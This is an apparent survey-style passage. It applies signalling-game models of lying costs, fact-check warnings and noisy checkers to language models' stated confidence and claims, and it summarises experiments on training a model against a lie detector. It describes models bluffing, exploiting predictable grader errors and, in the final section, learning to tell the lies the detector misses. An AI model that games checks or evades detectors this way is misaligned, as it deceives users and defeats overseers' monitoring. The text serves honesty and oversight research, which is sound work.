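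A model may say 90% when its true chance of being right is 60%, either because raters reward confidence or because it misjudges its own knowledge. A squared-error penalty pushes the stated number towards 60% in both cases, so the cause hardly matters to someone who only wants reliable percentages.

The distinction does matter if the model can avoid being scored. With a squared-error penalty and no reward for right answers, a model that could score zero by withholding its confidence would do so whenever it was less than certain, because honestly reporting its doubt would score below zero on average. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this because an honest model earns p² on average, which is never negative.

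Grading mistakes also distort stated confidence, because the penalty trains a model to state the chance that the grader will mark its answer right. If the grader accepts every right answer and one in five wrong answers, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores best by stating 68%. When the grader shares a popular misconception, the penalty encourages a model that knows the misconception is false to give it as the answer with high confidence, which is a lie in Sobel's terms.

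A model's calibration can improve because it has stopped bluffing or because it has become better at judging what it knows. A count of right and wrong answers can't distinguish these explanations, so anyone who takes better calibration as evidence of a more honest model needs separate evidence about what information the model had when it answered.

Repeated sampling offers some evidence of whether a wrong answer is a bluff or a sincere mistake. If a model is asked for a date many times and its answers are widely scattered, a confident reply is probably a bluff, whereas the same wrong date every time suggests a sincere mistake. Wei and colleagues drew 256 answers to each training question but used only whether any of them was right. If none was, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave the model a full point for abstaining. This did slightly worse than the plain three-valued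 reward, which they attributed to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

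## What changes when detection warns the listener and does not fine the speaker?

Every penalty considered so far has been a fine, which lowers the sender's payoff when the checker catches a false claim, even if the receiver never hears about it. A checker can instead show its result to the receiver without fining the sender. Fact-check labels on social media work this way, as would a lie detector that put a warning beside a language model's answer. The sender then loses only if the receiver reacts to the warning in a way the sender dislikes.

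Developers can use the same detector to fine a model, by lowering its training reward when the detector flags an answer, or to warn users, by showing them the flag. If the reward depends on how much users rely on the model, a warning can also affect training, but only by changing what users do.

Warnings, like Kartik's lying cost, span the range between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, point out that a detector that gives alarms at random leaves cheap talk unchanged, while a perfect detector turns it into disclosure. Theorists disagree about whether better detection reduces lying between those extremes. One reason is that when a detector catches more lies, listeners can put more trust in the claims it doesn't flag, which makes an undetected lie more valuable.

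### A threat that stops every lie

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) has the most encouraging result. In its model, the sender and receiver have partly shared interests, and the receiver detects a false claim with known probability q. Every type of sender can then report truthfully in equilibrium, even for some q below one half.

In the pass-rate example with a bias of 0.1, a warning alone can deter a lie. Suppose every model reports honestly, the user believes any claim without a warning, and lying has no other effect on the model's loss. A model with a 60% pass rate has a loss of 0.01, because the user relies on its code ten points less than the model would like. Claiming 70% would remove that loss if the detector missed the lie. But if the user responds to a warning by not relying on the code at all, the caught model's loss is 0.7², or 0.49. Lying therefore raises the model's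 expected loss if q, the probability of detection, is above about 2%.

A model that fails every test gets zero reliance by being honest, so threatening it with zero reliance does not deter it from lying. Threatening it with full reliance can, because its ideal level is 0.1 and full reliance would give it a loss of 0.81. The user can therefore threaten to rely fully after a false claim below 50%, and not at all after a false claim of 50% or more. With these responses, honesty is best for every model when q is between about 4% and 96%.

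Shared interests matter here because the model's payoff is highest when the user relies on its code somewhat more than the code deserves, and falls if the user relies on it even more. The user therefore always has some response that would leave the model worse off. If a sender's payoff always rises with reliance and its code fails every test, a warning cannot make it worse off.

The upper limit on q exists because a model can gain from a lie that is likely to be detected. Suppose q is 99% and the user responds to a warning with full reliance, which is the best outcome for a model with a 90% pass rate. If that model claims 10%, the detector will almost certainly warn the user. The model's expected loss is then 0.0081, less than the 0.01 it would lose by being honest. Other responses to warnings can raise the limit to about 98% at most. At exactly 100%, honesty works again, because every lie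 is detected and the user can respond to every warning with zero reliance.

Balbuzanov's general result has the same pattern. If senders can make only precise claims, full honesty is possible when detection is certain and when q is in a middle range, but not when q is close to 0 or just below 1. Better detection can therefore make the receiver's best possible outcome worse. If senders can also make vague claims, full honesty is possible whenever q is high enough.

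The threat is fragile because nobody lies in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the user should conclude from a warning. The theory allows the user to stop relying on the model entirely after a false claim of 70%, but that seems an odd response. If the user instead guessed that the true rate was 60%, a model with that rate would lose nothing when the detector caught it.

### Senders that always want more reliance

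In Dziuda and Salas's 2018 model, the sender wants a higher action whatever the truth is, so full honesty is impossible unless detection is certain. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes the equilibrium that Dziuda and Salas find when they restrict what the receiver can believe about unexpected messages. Low types claim to be high types, while middle and high types tell the truth. The receiver fully believes the middle types but can't tell honest high types from liars whom the detector missed.

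If the model's payoff is simply the user's reliance, the cutoffs for pass rates follow from the same two conditions as under a flat fine. Again, t* is the pass rate below which models lie, and A is the user's reliance after a high claim, now without a warning. A user who sees a warning knows only that the model is a liar and relies at the liars' average, t*/2. Indifference at the cutoff therefore requires

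t* = (1 − q)A + q·t*/2.

Only the uncaught liars now pull down the average A, so

(1 − q)t*(A − t*/2) = (1 − A)²/2.

Solving the two equations gives

t* = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q) and A = (2 − q)/(4 − 3q).

| Chance of detection q | Share of models that lie | Liars claim more than | Reliance after a warning | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 55% | 0.23 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.059 |
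| 0.8 | 25% | 75% | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.011 |

Detection reduces lying here, but slowly at first. Without a detector, half the models would lie and the user's loss would be 0.083.

At q = 0.5, a model with a 50% pass rate gets reliance of 0.50 if it is honest. If it lies, it is equally likely to get 0.60 without a warning or 0.20 with one, an average of 0.40. A warning would make the user mistake it for one of the worst models, so it would lose more from a warning than those models would. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, calls this an endogenous cost of lying because it comes from the receiver's beliefs and not from a fine.

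At q = 0.5, a lying model is caught half the time, and getting caught lowers reliance from 0.60 to 0.20, so its expected loss is 0.20. In the earlier calculation, a flat expected fine of 0.20 led 32% of models to lie, compared with 40% here. But the user's expected loss is lower with the warning, at 0.059 instead of 0.081 with the fine. The warning exposes half the liars to the user, which makes the remaining high claims more believable and so leads more models to lie.

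Sadakane and Tam give a reason for a warning to leave out the correct figure. If a check revealed the true pass rate, the receiver would rely on a model caught lying as much as if it had reported honestly, so nothing would discourage lying. Every model would exaggerate, and the reports would carry no information. They show that the receiver does better with a check that returns only "true" or "false" than with one that reveals the rate, when the two cost the receiver the same.

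That ranking depends on the receiver paying for checks. With a free check that revealed the true pass rate half the time, the user's expected loss would be 0.042 even if every report were uninformative, which is lower than the 0.059 for the free lie detector above.

When receivers choose whether to check, some lying must remain, because if nobody lied, nobody would check, and senders would gain from lying again. In Shaver's model, the sender doesn't know how hard it is for the receiver to check. As checking becomes almost effortless, the receiver checks almost every time, but the lowest type of sender still lies. An optional "verify this answer" button therefore can't end lying by this kind of sender, however easy it is to use.

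### Senders that commit in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) finds that better detection leads to more lying. The sender also wants the same action whatever the truth, but in Bayesian persuasion it commits to a reporting strategy before it learns the facts, and the receiver knows how often it will lie in each case. A deployed language model partly fits this setting because developers fix its weights before users ask anything, but users would also have to know how often it lies.

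Suppose 30% of a model's programs work and the rest are broken. The user installs a program if the chance that it works is at least one half, and the model gains from every installation. Without a detector, the model does best by calling every working program and three in seven broken ones "working". Half the programs it calls "working" then work, which is just enough to persuade the user to install them. The user installs 60% of all programs, although only 30% work.

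Now add a detector that catches false reports with probability q and never flags true ones. If the model lied as often as before, more than half of the unflagged "working" reports would be true. The model can therefore lie more before the user stops believing it. If it lies about a share x of the broken programs, the user remains just willing to install when

0.7 × x × (1 − q) = 0.3, or x = (3/7)/(1 − q).

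The user still installs 60% of programs for any q up to 4/7. At q = 4/7, the model lies about every broken program. Half of the installed programs are broken, so the user decides correctly 70% of the time, the same as if they never installed anything. Min and Ederer's formulas also cover values of q above 4/7.

| Chance of detection q | Broken programs called "working" | Working programs called "broken" | Programs installed | User's right decisions |
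|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 56% | 47% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 77% | 39% | 91% |

Detection helps the user only when the probability of detection, q, is above 4/7. Above that point, the model begins to lie about working programs too, which raises the number of installations. At q = 0.8, a model that was honest about working programs and lied about all the broken ones would persuade the user to install 44% of the time. By calling 56% of its working programs "broken", it raises this to 47%. If the detector flags a "broken" report, the user learns that the program works and installs it. If the detector doesn't flag the report, the program still has an even chance of working, which is enough for the user to install it.

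A model with a wider choice of reports can escape the detector. Suppose it says "this program may or may not work" about every working program and three in seven of the broken ones, and calls the rest "broken". None of these statements is false, so the detector never flags anything, and the user installs 60% of programs as before.

Min and Ederer also prove that when there are three or more possible facts, detection doesn't affect either side's payoff, however accurate it is. The model can then use a particular report only when that report is false. For example, it could report "crashes after an hour" both for working programs and for some that crash immediately. The user learns from a warning that the program doesn't crash after an hour, but not whether it works.

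Human senders may not respond this way. In Samad and Rentschler's experiment, reported in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, senders lied no more often when a device flagged some false messages than when there was no device. They attribute this to a dislike of lying, which Min and Ederer leave out. A model trained only on installations would lack this dislike unless it had acquired it elsewhere.

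Easier checking can also lead the sender to give the audience less information. This happens in Lukyanov and Safaryan's *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2026), where any verifiable claim must be true and the audience decides whether to check.

### False alarms

The detectors in these examples never flag a true claim. Pawlick and colleagues allow false alarms, in a game where the sender wants the receiver to guess wrong about which of two possibilities is true. Two detectors with the same gap between their true and false positive rates can produce very different rates of honesty when detection leads to a warning, although only that gap mattered when it led to a fine.

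Take a detector that flags 90% of lies and 30% of true statements, and suppose the two facts are about equally likely and equally important to the receiver. In equilibrium the receiver trusts unflagged messages and is undecided after an alarm. For that to happen, true and false alarms must be equally common, so the share of honest messages is

true positive rate / (true positive rate + false positive rate),

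or 75%. A more cautious detector might flag 70% of lies and 10% of true statements, which is the same gap of 60 points. The receiver then distrusts flagged messages and is undecided about unflagged ones. For unflagged truths and unflagged lies to be equally common, only 25% of messages can be honest.

The receiver guesses correctly 75% of the time with either detector, because a sender known to lie three times in four is as informative as one known to tell the truth three times in four. With a detector that flags 80% of lies and 20% of true statements, the receiver would be right 80% of the time. Pawlick and colleagues also find in their numerical examples that, for a given gap, the receiver does best when the detector's two error rates are equal. A developer who wants honest statements for their own sake would prefer the detector that raises more alarms.

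Senders can also gain from better detection. Pawlick and colleagues consider a company that disguises decoy computers as real ones to mislead attackers. If decoys are rare and attackers can't reliably detect the disguise, they attack everything, including the real machines. With a better detector, they sometimes hold back, which can leave the company better off.

In Min and Ederer's model, by contrast, a few false alarms hurt the sender without helping the receiver. If the detector catches half of all lies but also flags one true report in ten, the user in the program example installs 54% of programs and still makes the right decision only 70% of the time.

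### Why the models disagree

Whether the sender's commitment binds makes the largest difference. Min and Ederer also study a sender whose commitment may fail to bind. If it never binds and q is 0.5, then in the model's best equilibrium the sender calls every working program "broken" and relies on the detector to expose the lie. The user installs only when a warning shows that a "broken" program works, and makes the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 70% under full commitment with the same detector.

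Partial commitment can make better detection harmful. If the commitment binds one time in three, the share of decisions the user gets right rises to about 81% as q approaches 36%. Just above 36%, it falls back to 70%, because the model's reports become believable enough that the model can offset the detector by lying more.

A reputation can partly replace a formal commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender that meets one receiver after another, each of whom can compare its past reports with the facts. Only the sender knows its lying cost. In the program example, if receivers know that this cost is zero, the sender can get them to install at most 30% of programs. If they think it might be as high as half the gain from an installation, a sender whose cost is really zero can reach about 49%. This figure approaches 60%, the same as with commitment,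 as the highest cost they consider possible approaches the full gain. Such a sender builds trust by telling the truth, exploits it by lying, and then rebuilds it. Detection in Pei's model is perfect, but it comes only after the receiver who heard the lie has acted on it.

Whether a warning can deter every lie depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. In the quadratic pass-rate example, a detector that catches half of all lies can make every type honest if the bias is at most 1/4. Above that, no response by the listener to warnings can deter every lie.

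The effect also depends on what users conclude from a warning. In the Dziuda and Salas example at q = 0.5, 40% of models lie because users infer that a caught model is one of the worst. Suppose users instead treat a flagged report as if the model had said nothing, and set their reliance at the overall average of 0.50. A model with a 20% pass rate is then relied on more when it is caught lying than when it tells the truth. The same equations, with 0.50 in place of t*/2, give a lying share of 54%, which is higher than with no detector. A label that tells people only to disregard a claim could therefore encourage lying.

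A rival's report can also act as a warning. In Vaccari's *Competition in Signaling* (2021), two senders with opposed interests know the same fact, and each bears a lying cost. If their reports conflict, the receiver knows that at least one is false but not which. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium, and full revelation requires implausible beliefs. But both senders tell the truth when the facts strongly favour one choice, because the lying cost of reversing the receiver's decision would exceed what a sender could gain.

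## Should the penalty fall on false statements or on false beliefs?

In practice, a checker compares a claim with a stand-in for the truth, such as a test suite, a reference answer or an accounting rule, and the stand-in can be wrong. Random errors that a model can't predict do little harm under a squared penalty, because they add the same amount to the expected penalty for every claim. Errors that the model can predict do more harm, because it can lower its expected penalty by repeating them.

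Suppose a program handles 60% of the cases that matter to the user but passes 75% of the developer's tests because many of them are easy. The model knows both figures. The fixed grader's reward is the claimed figure, as a fraction, minus k times the squared gap between the claim and 75%. At k = 5, the model does best by claiming 85%. At k = 50, it does best by claiming 76%, and no value of k brings the best claim below 75%. Claiming the true figure of 60% would incur a penalty of 0.11 at k = 5 and 1.1 at k = 50.

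A second program that handles 80% of the user's cases and also passes 75% of the tests would lead to the same claims. A user can learn to subtract the exaggeration, but can't tell the two programs apart, however large the penalty is.

### Adding a cost for misleading the user

Bertomeu and Cheynel study a sender with two separate costs. The first, a cost of lying in Sobel's terms, depends on how far the claim is from what the checker treats as correct. The second, a cost of deception, depends on how far the user's belief ends up from the sender's own. US securities law has both. The regulator can penalize a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, whereas damages at trial typically depend on the loss the misstatement caused.

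In their model, quality t can be any number, with a normal distribution around an average of zero, so the scale has no top to force pooling. The sender has its own reading of quality, s, which may contain some error. It also knows the checker's error, x, so it knows that the checker will treat s + x as the correct claim. After a claim m, the user estimates quality at P(m). The sender's payoff is

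P(m) − (c/2)(m − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(m) − λs)².

The first term means that the sender always gains from a higher estimate. The lying cost has intensity c, and the deception cost has intensity e. The sender's own best estimate of quality is λs, where λ is the variance of t divided by the variance of s. If the sender knows the truth exactly, λ is 1.

Suppose the user raises the estimate by β for each unit added to the claim. The sender then raises its claim until the gain from one more unit equals the added penalties:

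β = c(m − s − x) + eβ(P(m) − λs).

The user, who understands this, chooses the β that gives the most accurate estimates. Both conditions hold when

−eβ² + β(eλ − cΔ) + c = 0,

where Δ is the variance of the checker's standard, s + x, divided by the variance of t. A noisier checker has a higher Δ. The equation has one positive solution, and the average exaggeration is β/c if the checker's errors average zero.

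For example, let λ = 1 and Δ = 1.5, and measure quality so that its variance is 1. The checker's error then has a variance of 0.5. With c = 1 and no deception cost, the equation is 1 − 1.5β = 0, so β is 0.67. With c = 1 and e = 1, the equation is β² + 0.5β − 1 = 0, so β is 0.78. The remaining variance in the table is the user's uncertainty about quality after reading the claim.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | User's sensitivity β | Average exaggeration | Remaining variance | Sender's expected penalties |
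|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.004 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.68 |

Without a deception cost, the sender's claim repeats the checker's error in full. Raising c from 1 to 4 cuts the exaggeration to a quarter but gives the user no more information.

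Adding a deception cost of e = 1 at c = 1 makes the report much more informative. If the checker overrates an average program by one unit, the user overestimates its quality by 0.67 without the deception cost. With it, the sender passes on only 62% of the checker's error, and the user overestimates by 0.49. If a program really is one unit better than average, the user's estimate rises by 0.86 with the deception cost, compared with 0.67 without it.

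The average exaggeration also rises, from 0.67 to 0.78. A penalty on false beliefs doesn't restrain predictable exaggeration, because the user subtracts it and isn't misled. Once claims contain less of the checker's error, the user responds more strongly to them, so each unit of exaggeration gains more.

When e is 1, raising the lying cost from 1 to 4 has the opposite effects. Exaggeration falls to 0.18, but the remaining variance nearly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.27. With the higher lying cost, the sender loses more by leaving out an error it knows about.

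### Kartik's sender and a noisy checker

The sender in Kartik's quadratic example already has a deception cost, although his model doesn't call it that, because it loses if the user's reliance exceeds the truth by more than b. Apart from a constant, the gain from a higher estimate and the deception cost combine into

−(e/2)(P(m) − λs − 1/e)²,

which is the payoff of a sender with a bias of 1/e. Kartik's intensity k corresponds to c/e.

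*Private Languages* by Bertomeu uses Kartik's payoffs directly and calls each sender's private benchmark its anchor. When the anchor equals the truth plus a normally distributed error, the receiver's sensitivity solves the same equation as in the example above, with k in place of c/e.

Raising k therefore leaves the user with less information. With the variances in the example, the remaining variance is 0.14 at k = 1 and 0.27 at k = 4, and it approaches 0.33 as k grows. The bias affects only the average exaggeration, which is βb/k, slightly less than the b/k that an exact checker would produce.

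In the earlier sections, a higher k always helped the user, but there the checker was exact and the scale ended at 100%. With a noisy checker and the same scale, a higher k should shrink the pool of models that claim 100%, but also put more of the checker's error into the claims below 100%. Neither paper works out the net effect.

If sender and receiver nearly agree, they may do better without an anchor. Cheap talk can then use very narrow intervals, whereas reports tied to a noisy anchor still carry its error. Under some symmetry assumptions, Bertomeu proves that when the bias is small enough, both sides prefer plain cheap talk to cheap talk combined with an anchored number, and prefer that combination to the number alone. In his example with a moderate bias, the combination does best. An analyst who issues a "buy" recommendation with a price target uses this combination.

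The anchor doesn't need to contain information about the truth. If better types gain more from raising the receiver's action, they move further from the same anchor, and the receiver can learn from how far they move. In the normal-quadratic case, this works only when the reporting cost and the anchor's variance match exactly, so I would treat it as a curiosity.

### Full revelation from a vanishing penalty

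At c = 0.1 and e = 1, the user learns almost everything about quality, even though the lying cost is a tenth of its value at c = 1. As c falls further, the remaining variance goes to zero for any fixed deception cost, however noisy the checker is. But when c is exactly zero, the only equilibrium of this linear kind is babbling, which reveals nothing. Bertomeu and Cheynel describe it as a paradox that the smallest lying cost should give full revelation.

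As c falls, the checker's error disappears from the claims, because the sender faces a smaller penalty for leaving it out but loses as much as before by misleading the user. The exaggeration β/c also grows without limit. It is 9.5 at c = 0.1 and 99.5 at c = 0.01, where the sender's expected penalties reach about 50. The user can still subtract 99.5, because at that point one more unit of exaggeration would add as much in penalties as the sender gained from it.

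At c = 0, exaggeration in cheap talk escalates without limit, so only reports of broad intervals can convey anything.

Full revelation also requires the deception cost. If e is zero, the remaining variance is 0.33 at every positive c and jumps to 1 when c reaches zero.

Tiny lying costs are also unreliable because, whenever both costs are positive, there is a second linear equilibrium, in which the user takes a higher claim as worse news. At c = 0.1 and e = 1, almost all the variance remains in this equilibrium (0.996), but the sender's expected penalties are only 0.61, compared with 4.58 in the first equilibrium. As c vanishes, the second equilibrium turns into babbling. A sender with small lying costs may therefore prefer the equilibrium in which the user learns almost nothing.

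The sender's losses depend heavily on how one reaches full revelation. Bertomeu shows that they stay finite if quality has a minimum and a maximum but claims have no upper limit. With true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.3, the average lying cost approaches 0.3 as k goes to zero. But models would then have to claim pass rates far above 100%, which a real report doesn't allow.

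A large deception cost works better. Only the ratio of e to c affects how much the user learns, so c = 1 with e = 10 is as informative as c = 0.1 with e = 1, but with a tenth of the exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel calculate that when e is very large, the sender's expected penalties are lowest if c equals λ divided by the standard deviation of the checker's error. In the example, that c is about 1.4 and the expected penalties are about 0.71. A lower c would allow more exaggeration, and a higher one would penalize the sender more for correcting the checker. When the checker is noisier, it is worth penalizing false statements less.

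### Claims that are both untrue and misleading

Even at the cheapest c, this approach penalizes a sender for departing from the checker's standard when the checker is wrong. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore add a term to the penalty that depends on both gaps:

(h/2)(m − s − x)(P(m) − λs).

When a claim is above the checker's standard, the term raises the penalty if the user's estimate is also too high and lowers the penalty if the estimate is too low. Similarly, a court might reduce the fine for a false statement that could not have deceived anyone.

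If this is the only penalty, the sender passes on exactly half of the checker's error, whatever the value of h. The remaining variance in the example is 0.09, compared with 0.33 when only lying is costly.

The joint term is more useful combined with the other two. With c = 1, e = 100 and h = 20, the remaining variance is 0.004, the average exaggeration is 0.09, and the sender's expected penalty is 0.004. Without the joint term, the same c and e would leave less variance (0.00005), but the average exaggeration would be 1.0 and the expected penalty 0.74.

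The value of 20 is the largest h that never turns the total penalty into a reward. At that value, the three terms combine into a single square,

½[√c(m − s − x) + √e(P(m) − λs)]²,

and the two gaps can cancel. If the checker underrates a program, the model can claim more than the standard allows at almost no cost, as long as the user still slightly underestimates the program. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that as e grows, with h kept near this limit, the user learns everything the sender knows and the expected penalty goes to zero.

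### When some senders exaggerate more than others

Subtracting the average exaggeration gives the user the true rate only if the models also exaggerate by the same amount. In the fixed-grader formula, a model exaggerates by g/(2k), where g is the reward for each unit claimed. Suppose k is 5 for half the models and 2.5 for the rest, perhaps because the checker misses more of their false claims, and the user can't tell which kind wrote a report. With g = 1, the models add either 10 or 20 points, so a claim of 75% could come from a true rate of 65% or 55%. The user's best estimate is 60%, which is off by five points in either case.

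Doubling g doubles the exaggerations to 20 and 40 points and the user's error to ten points. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove a general version of this in *Muddled Information*. Their agents differ in their "natural action" (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and their "gaming ability" (how easily they can raise that action). As the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing an action to additional observers can therefore make it less informative to the existing ones.

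The remedy is for whoever uses the claims to respond less to them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives an example in which an unsuspecting decision-maker raises the estimate by one unit for each unit reported. Agents then start gaming the reports, and the decision-maker adjusts until the response is the best one for the reports it produces, at 0.7. Committing to a response of only 0.6 makes decisions more accurate because agents game less. If gaming ability is unrelated to the quality being estimated, these figures imply that the mean squared error falls from about 0.30 to 0.27 of the original variance.

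The commitment is hard to keep because, once agents have adjusted to a response of 0.6, the data would justify a response of about 0.75, so each user would do better to respond more. A developer can commit more easily by writing the lower weight into the training reward. Crediting only 80% of each claimed number now reduces the exaggerations to 8 and 16 points and the user's error to four. The same discount gave the user no new information when all models had the same k.

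A stronger lying cost helps here too, since doubling k for every model halves the user's error. This effect opposes the one found for noisy checkers. In an appendix, Bertomeu and Cheynel combine the two problems by letting senders differ in how much they want to raise the user's estimate. Raising c from a low level then makes reports more informative because exaggeration varies less between senders. Raising it beyond some point makes reports less informative because the checker's error outweighs that gain.

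Evidence from Brazil shows that higher stakes don't always make a measure worse. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. Higher stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at university, perhaps because whatever helps a student prepare for an exam may also help there. In slides for their paper on manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that their advice reverses if the decision-maker wants to identify gaming ability itself. A user who wants working code has no such reason to value a model's skill at getting false claims past a checker.

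### What a grader would need to observe

A grader can penalize a false statement with only the claim and a standard to compare it with. To penalize a false belief, it needs to know what the user believed after reading the claim, and it needs evidence about the truth that doesn't come from that standard. If the claim is about a program, for example, a developer could ask users how many of their cases they expect the code to handle, and later record how many it did handle.

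The deception cost compares the user's estimate with the model's own estimate, but a grader can use the actual outcome in place of the model's estimate. As with the Brier score, this substitution adds only a constant to the average penalty.

A grader given only the response and the test log can't penalize deception in this sense. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider an enforcer who knows the claim and the standard, s + x, but never learns the state. The enforcer uses those two numbers to work out what the user should have believed, and penalizes the difference. In every linear equilibrium, this penalty doesn't change how informative the reports are. If two programs have the same test results but different quality, the enforcer has the same information about both, so the penalty creates no incentive to report them differently. A developer who tells a grader to mark down "misleading" answers, but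 gives it only the reference answer, may just be adding a second check for false statements.

Developers could use another language model as a stand-in for the user, asking it to read the response and estimate the program's quality. The result then depends on how that reader interprets claims. If it takes every claim literally, P(m) equals m, and a sender that knows the truth does best to claim

m = t + (1 + cx)/(c + e).

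At c = 1, raising e from zero to 1 halves both the average exaggeration and the share of the checker's error that passes into the claim. The deception penalty then acts as an ordinary lying cost with a more accurate standard. Bertomeu and Cheynel's prediction that exaggeration will rise applies only if the reader learns how much to subtract and responds more strongly as claims become more informative. A reader that the developer keeps retraining on actual outcomes would come closer to doing so.

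Real users differ in the same way. With a careful reader in training, raising e from 0 to 1 at c = 1 helps users who discount claims, but it increases the average overestimate of quality from 0.67 to 0.78 for users who take claims literally. Raising both costs can help both groups. At c = 4 and e = 40, the remaining variance for careful users is 0.004, and the average exaggeration is 0.24.

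## What happens when language models are trained with penalties on detected lies?

The main experiments that penalize lies in language models use a lie detector that either flags a whole reply as deceptive or passes it. They don't measure what users come to believe. The penalty is flat, so a small lie that is detected reduces the reward as much as a large one.

### A lie detector in the training pipeline

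Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider a developer who has two kinds of labellers to judge a model's replies. Cheap labellers can't recognise lies and tend to prefer them to the truth. In a talk on the same work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) explains that a lie has fewer constraints, since the model can claim to have solved a problem that it couldn't solve. Expensive labellers recognise lies and strongly prefer the truth, but the developer can't afford to have them review everything, so they see only the replies that a lie detector flags.

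For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations written by other language models. Each contains background facts for an assistant, a question from a user, and two possible replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The background facts include a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply describes the glitch, and the deceptive one says nothing unusual happened. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

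Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to build the detector, a simple classifier that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B halfway through the network. They used another 90% for training, with simulated labellers. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards set how often a labeller prefers one reply to the other. Labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for the second figure, but the rewards imply 12%.)

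A second network, the reward model, then learns from these choices to score replies. The later training does not use the detector, so the penalty affects the policy only through the labels.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. In GRPO, which is on-policy, the policy generates eight replies to each prompt and learns from the reward model's scores. DPO, which is off-policy, trains the policy directly on the stored pairs of replies instead of on replies it generates. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained policies' replies to new prompts were lies. Its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

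The results below are for three of the trained policies, each tested on the same 100 prompts. The true positive rate is the share of lies in the dataset that the detector flags.

| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Before training, Llama lied in 22% of its replies, often because, in the background facts, outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. With on-policy training, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 75%, though this threshold varied between experiments and was nearer 60% in some. With off-policy training, the share rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

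### Why a 57% chance of detection didn't deter lying

The rewards should have made lying a bad bet. If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the lie has an average reward of

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

Telling the truth has a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if the probability of detection, p, is below 1/3. A lie's average reward is 0.29 when the detector's true positive rate is 57%, and −0.1 when it is 70%. Yet the policy trained with the 57% detector lied almost every time.

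The calculation fails because 57% is an average over the lies in DolusChat, and the policy's lies aren't a random sample of those. Suppose the detector always catches 70% of the possible lies and always misses the other 30%. A policy that lies at random averages −0.1, but one that tells only the lies the detector misses gets 2 every time. On-policy training makes high-scoring replies more frequent, so it moves the policy towards those lies. Consistent with this, Cundy and Gleave found that the detector used in training rarely flagged the lies that the deceptive policies ended up telling.

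A policy that could find any available lie would therefore choose the one with the lowest p and average 2 − 3p. For honesty to be optimal, the detector would have to catch every kind of lie at least a third of the time, which a true positive rate of 70%, or even 95%, doesn't guarantee.

In Kartik's lying-cost model, the cost depends only on the claim and the truth, so a sender can reduce it only by making a claim closer to the truth. The earlier calculations make bigger lies easier to catch, but they still give every lie of the same size the same chance of detection. With a learned detector, two replies that state the same falsehood about the same fact can have different chances of detection. Training can therefore lower a lie's expected penalty by changing how the model states it, without making the lie any smaller.

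Random audits don't have this weakness, because the policy can't affect which replies the developer checks. They might have been enough to deter lying in this experiment. Half the replies in the dataset are lies, so a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% sends about 40% of all replies to the costly labellers. If those labellers reviewed a random 40% of replies instead, a lie would earn an average reward of about 0.8, less than a truthful reply earns, and the policy couldn't raise that average by telling different lies.

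The detector is much more useful when lies are rare. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset in which only one reply in ten is a lie, and a cheaper detector that flags 80% of lies and 5% of true replies. Building and using this detector would require costly labels for about 15% of replies. If the same number of labels were used for random checks, a lie would receive an average reward of 1.55, so the policy would gain by lying. With the detector, the average would be −0.4, as long as the policy didn't learn which lies the detector misses.

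### Why the penalty worked with better detectors

If a single undetected kind of lie is enough, it is harder to explain why the policy trained with the 95% detector was mostly honest.

The outcome depends partly on how well the reward model learns from the labels which lies go undetected. With a detector that catches 95% of lies, only one lie in twenty in the training data is undetected, so the reward model sees few examples and tends to give all lies a low score. Cundy and Gleave measured this in a variant where the reward model learned from the exact rewards. When the detector's true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised fell from about 55% to about 35%, and the share of lies in the trained policies' replies fell from about 90% to close to 25%.

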